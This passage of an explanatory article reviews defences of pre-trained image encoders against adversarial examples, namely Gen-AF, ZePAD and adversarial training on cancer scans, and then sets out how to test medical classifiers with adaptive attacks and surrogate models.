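Another possible weakness is that the published algorithm computes the altered training images only once, before fine-tuning starts. If the researchers' code does the same, the network never trains against attacks on its current weights, even though the formula for adversarial training requires this. That could partly explain why Gen-AF took only 20.9 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 60.9 for a standard adversarial training method.

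Gen-AF also did well against visible patches when Zhou and colleagues degraded the images first, with the hardened model recognising more than 90% of the traffic signs that carried a patch. This is relevant to the case of the dishonest ophthalmologist who attaches a patch to the camera lens, but a traffic sign is probably easier to read than a retina once the image is blurred.

### Combining three backbones

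In February 2026, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, claimed to have hardened public backbones without losing clean accuracy. Their method, ZePAD, uses three backbones instead of one. Two are public backbones that learned by different self-supervised methods and then went through adversarial fine-tuning. The developer trains the third on unaltered local images. Each has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages their answers with weights that depend on their confidence:

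$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i \, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}$$

Here mᵢ is the probability that classifier i assigns to its top answer. A classifier that is 90% confident gets about 3.7 times as much weight as one that is 60% confident. The weighting is meant to favor the locally trained network on clean images and the hardened ones on altered images, where each should be more confident. In practice it adds little. In a CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under attack was 77.7% with the weighting and 75.8% with a plain average, and clean accuracy was almost the same.

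With ImageNet backbones, ZePAD's average accuracy under AdvEncoder ranged from 62% to 87% over the same six tasks, compared with 13–43% for undefended models. An ablation on animal photographs, using a backbone pre-trained on CIFAR-10, helps explain the improvement.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One public backbone, no defence | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three backbones, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
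| Two hardened public backbones | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Adding two backbones raised accuracy under attack by 24 points before any hardening, probably because the attacker had computed the pattern on only one of the three. Adversarial fine-tuning added another 15 points. The gain in clean accuracy came mainly from the locally trained backbone, since the two hardened backbones alone did slightly worse than the single undefended backbone.

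The claim of no loss has some support but doesn't hold everywhere. Full ZePAD did at least as well on clean images as the three backbones without adversarial fine-tuning. But in a harder test, where the attacker knew both public backbones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 92.9%, compared with 94.8% for the undefended models, and one pair of backbones lost 6.3 points.

Lei and colleagues call this harder test white-box, but the attacker still lacked the locally trained backbone. ZePAD's average accuracy under attack ranged from 52% to 89% across the six tasks. Lei and colleagues also tried the other four universal attacks, but no attack that targeted the combined output of all three networks.

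They also say that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but these figures seem to come from backbones with different pre-training. Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 62.8% to 68.7% when the ImageNet backbone is the same.

ZePAD can also detect altered images by flagging any image on which the hardened networks are more confident than the local one by at least 0.1. Average detection accuracy ranged from 63.9% on house numbers to 82.5% on CIFAR-10. Even 82.5% accuracy would cause many false alarms if few images were altered. If 20 of 1,000 images were altered and the detector were right 82.5% of the time on both altered and clean images, it would catch 16 or 17 altered images and wrongly flag about 170 clean ones.

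Running time increases by only about 30%. A hospital with few scans may have more trouble training a useful local backbone.

### Tests on medical images

Neither group tested its defence on medical images. The Gen-AF experiments used photographs of only 64 by 64 pixels, while the retinal photographs in the 2021 transfer experiment had 64 times as many. A defence that works on small photographs may not work as well on large scans, where an attacker can spread the change over many more pixels.

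In 2021, researchers tried adversarial training on networks for detecting cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. All the networks used pre-trained VGG16, and half the images in each training batch were altered using projected gradient descent (PGD).

| | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before hardening | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.004, before hardening | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
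| Largest gain on altered images from hardening | 42.9 points | 35.7 points | 73.2 points |

Hardening helped with all three kinds of scan, but less as the attacks grew stronger, and the researchers still considered the results far from satisfactory. In other early tests on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, adversarial training generally didn't make the models more robust. Differences in the training procedure may explain the disagreement.

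The effect on clean accuracy depends partly on the budget used in training. In the cancer tests, too small a budget gave little protection, while one above a certain size stopped the network from learning, so it did badly on both clean and altered images. A developer therefore can't simply copy a budget that worked on everyday photographs.

These tests also can't show whether a developer should keep ImageNet weights, because they included no randomly initialised networks and didn't measure transfer between separately trained models.

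The cancer tests suggested that adversarial examples could also help identify unreliable classifications. Scans whose classification changed after a very small perturbation were more likely to be misclassified even without an attack. Setting aside the most sensitive scans raised accuracy on the rest by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. A hospital could send those sensitive scans to a radiologist, although this wouldn't necessarily catch an attack.

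### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack wasn't designed to defeat it. Bortsova and colleagues noted in 2021 that some published defences fail easily once the attacker knows about them.

An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the model. If F is the complete system, including any step that cleans the image, and s is a detector's suspicion score, the attacker can look for the change that maximises

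$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \beta\, s(x+\delta)$$

within the perturbation budget. The first term rewards a wrong diagnosis and the second penalises changes that the detector would notice. The attacker chooses β to balance the two.

An attacker could try to adapt to either defense without the hospital's weights. For Gen-AF, the attacker could download the same backbone, harden it by running the published code on a public dataset for the task, and compute PGD attacks on the result. This surrogate would probably resemble the target more than the original backbone does. For ZePAD, the attacker could train a substitute for the private backbone, attack the weighted average of all three networks, and try to keep the difference in confidence below 0.1.

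The published results for the two defences are therefore little evidence of how well they would withstand such an attacker. His attack might still fail, since hardening may have removed the weaknesses it relies on, but this needs to be tested.

Testers also need to check that their attack works properly. Under the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues (2019), which Bortsova and colleagues summarise, an attack adapted to the system should do at least as much damage as any other. If a perturbation made on an unrelated surrogate does more damage, the adaptive attack may be badly tuned, or the defence may have made the model's gradients misleading without making the model robust.

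### How to measure the result

Bortsova and colleagues recommend setting ε separately for each type of image, at the largest value that keeps the perturbation within a stated limit on visibility. They suggest that the best way to check visibility would be a blinded study in which medical experts look at the images. Testing with a smaller ε can make a model look safer than it is. In their retinal experiment with randomly initialised models, the AUC under PGD was 0.72 at ε = 0.01 but 0.56 at ε = 0.02, where the perturbation was still almost imperceptible.

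The tester should then attack both the original and the hardened model with several surrogates. A reasonable set of tests for a medical model would be:

| What the attacker has | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| The final weights and all details of the defence | The worst case |
| A surrogate with the same starting weights, architecture, training images and defence | The worst case without access to the final weights |
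| The same surrogate, trained on other patients | How much a private archive helps |
| The same surrogate, with a different architecture or different starting weights | How much each of these choices helps |
| Only the public backbone | The risk from an attacker with no medical training images |

Changing one thing at a time shows which differences protect the model. Sharing image preprocessing, a loss function or data augmentation can also make two models more alike, so Bortsova and colleagues suggest varying these too. The tester should train several surrogates for each row and report clean performance before and after hardening.

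The worst case can differ greatly from the most realistic one. For the pre-trained retinal models in the 2021 experiment, the AUC under attack ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, depending on the surrogate. Reporting only the highest figure would make the model look safe, while the lowest alone would hide that many attackers would be much less successful.

Bortsova and colleagues accept that a company testing its own closed system may focus on the attacks it considers most likely and keep the test procedure private. A regulator should still see the worst-case result, because the result for likely attacks depends on the company's guess about what attackers know.
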